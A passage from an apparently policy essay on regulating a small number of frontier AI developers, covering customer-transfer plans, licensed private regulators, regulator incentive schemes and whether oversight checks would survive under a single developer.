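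They admit that theory doesn't show their measures will work. They disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if the idea is adopted. The records and clocks would mainly improve detection, and they seem cheap enough to be worth trying. The stop would help the other two steps more, but only if the person with the power to order it were willing to use it against a company whose staff they saw every day.

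### Somewhere for customers to go

A plan for moving customers away from a suspended developer would make the threat of suspension more credible. In the earlier credibility test, suspending one of three developers caused a public loss of 17 if rivals could replace half of its service, slightly more than the deterrent benefit of 15. If a plan let rivals replace 60%, the loss would fall to 13 and the threat would become credible. With two developers, the only rival would have to replace more than 70% for the threat to be credible.

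British energy companies show how such a plan can work and where it fails. When wholesale prices jumped in 2021, nearly 30 suppliers went out of business within about a year. The regulator, Ofgem, moved most of their customers to other suppliers without interrupting their gas or electricity. But Bulb, which had around 1.5 million customers, was too large for the usual procedure, so the government had to fund it until a rival took it over.

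Switching AI models is harder than switching electricity suppliers, because customers build software around how a particular model behaves. Even the Pentagon took months to replace Claude. A useful plan would require large customers to test a second model in advance and let rivals rent the suspended developer's chips, since customers can't switch if nobody else has the computing power to serve them.

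Officials may still decide not to use a plan for a company's failure. Credit Suisse had one, as large banks must, but the Swiss authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS instead. Regular rehearsals might make officials more confident about using the plan, and would at least show them which customers couldn't move to another provider.

### A market in private regulators

A government that can't hire enough experts could let private companies do the regulating. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that the government set the required results, license private regulators whose methods achieve them, and make each developer hire one. For example, it might require high confidence that a model wouldn't help a terrorist group produce biological toxins. An expert panel would license companies that could test for this. Each frontier developer would have to sign up with one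 by a set date, but could switch later.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but shouldn't be able to compete on leniency, because the government would keep checking their results and could revoke their licences. Hadfield and Clark hope the business would attract investors and engineers who would never join a government agency. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

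They acknowledge that two or three developers would probably be too few to support a competitive market of regulators. Each regulator needs several clients and a real risk of losing some. Six developers might support two regulators with three clients each. If the government revoked one regulator's licence, the other would have a monopoly. Officials would then find it very hard to revoke the remaining licence, so the problem of a company too important to punish would have moved from the developers to their regulators.

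Government checks could make up for some of the missing clients. In the earlier auditing example, a cover-up had a 10% chance of coming to light, and an auditor gained from honesty only if it had at least five clients. With three clients, that chance would have to exceed 13%, and with two clients 20%. Repeat tests like those in Gujarat might raise it that far, provided the government removed the licences of regulators it caught. Hadfield and Clark's own examples of failure aren't encouraging. Credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Federal Aviation Administration was badly underfunding its oversight of Boeing's checks before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

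How the government pays private regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled developers that can see how hard their regulator is trying. In their model, if the government pays a bounty for each unsafe developer caught, good regulators scare developers into behaving and then have nobody left to catch. The regulators stop investing in better tests, and the developers become careless again. Bova and colleagues found that it works better to pay regulators all the time and take the money back if they miss an unsafe developer.

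The simulation had 50 developers and 50 regulators, so it doesn't show whether the scheme would work with six developers. The basic incentive should remain, since a regulator with only one client would still want to keep its fee. But the government must discover what the regulator missed, and the reason for using private regulators was that the government lacked expertise.

A market that served only five or six frontier developers therefore looks too small to discipline itself. Hadfield and Clark suggest that regulators could work in many countries to gain customers. Regulators could also test models for banks, hospitals and carmakers. Either would make a regulator less dependent on any one frontier developer. But a market for the frontier alone would save the government little effort, because overseeing two regulators isn't much easier than overseeing six companies. The government would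 save much more effort by overseeing ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

### What is left with one developer

| Rule | Step it mainly improves | With one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors whom the state assigns and pays from a levy | Detection | Works if the law makes the developer pay |
| Agencies that take turns | Willingness | Works |
| Several agencies, each able to act alone | Willingness | Works unless one official controls them all |
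| Public-interest groups with a right to sue | Willingness | Works, though judges may fear a shutdown |
| Published decision records | Detection | Works while the developer keeps publishing honestly |
| Stops on single training runs or models | Credible sanction | Works if an outsider holds the stop |
| Plans for moving customers | Credible sanction | Fails without a foreign or publicly run substitute |
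| Licensed private regulators | Detection | Fails as a market |

Suppose a government had one developer and three independent agencies, each with a 30% chance of acting. At least one would act 66% of the time. If suspending the whole company were still the main penalty, the chance of a consequence would rise only from 0.03 to 0.06. If narrow stops also raised the chance of a credible sanction from 0.10 to 0.50, the chance of a consequence would be 0.28, which is still lower than with six developers and none of these rules.

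These checks would also have to last. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several for a single government project, including a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block the training of new models. Separate teams would estimate and manage the risks, with estimates made at each checkpoint, and both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Forethought suggests limiting the project's political lobbying and media investments, and letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them.

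Forethought's doubt about whether safeguards would last applies to all of these, because they are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A single project would publish its risk analyses only as long as the people in charge wanted to or someone could force them to. If the project became powerful enough, it isn't clear who could force them to. If there were a 10% chance each year that the government would abandon the checks, they would have a 59% chance of lasting five years.

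Competition also depends on policy, since a government can approve mergers or give all its contracts to one company. But combining six developers would take several large, public deals, and shareholders and customers could object to each. By contrast, a president who wanted to weaken a board inside a secret project might only need to leave its seats empty.
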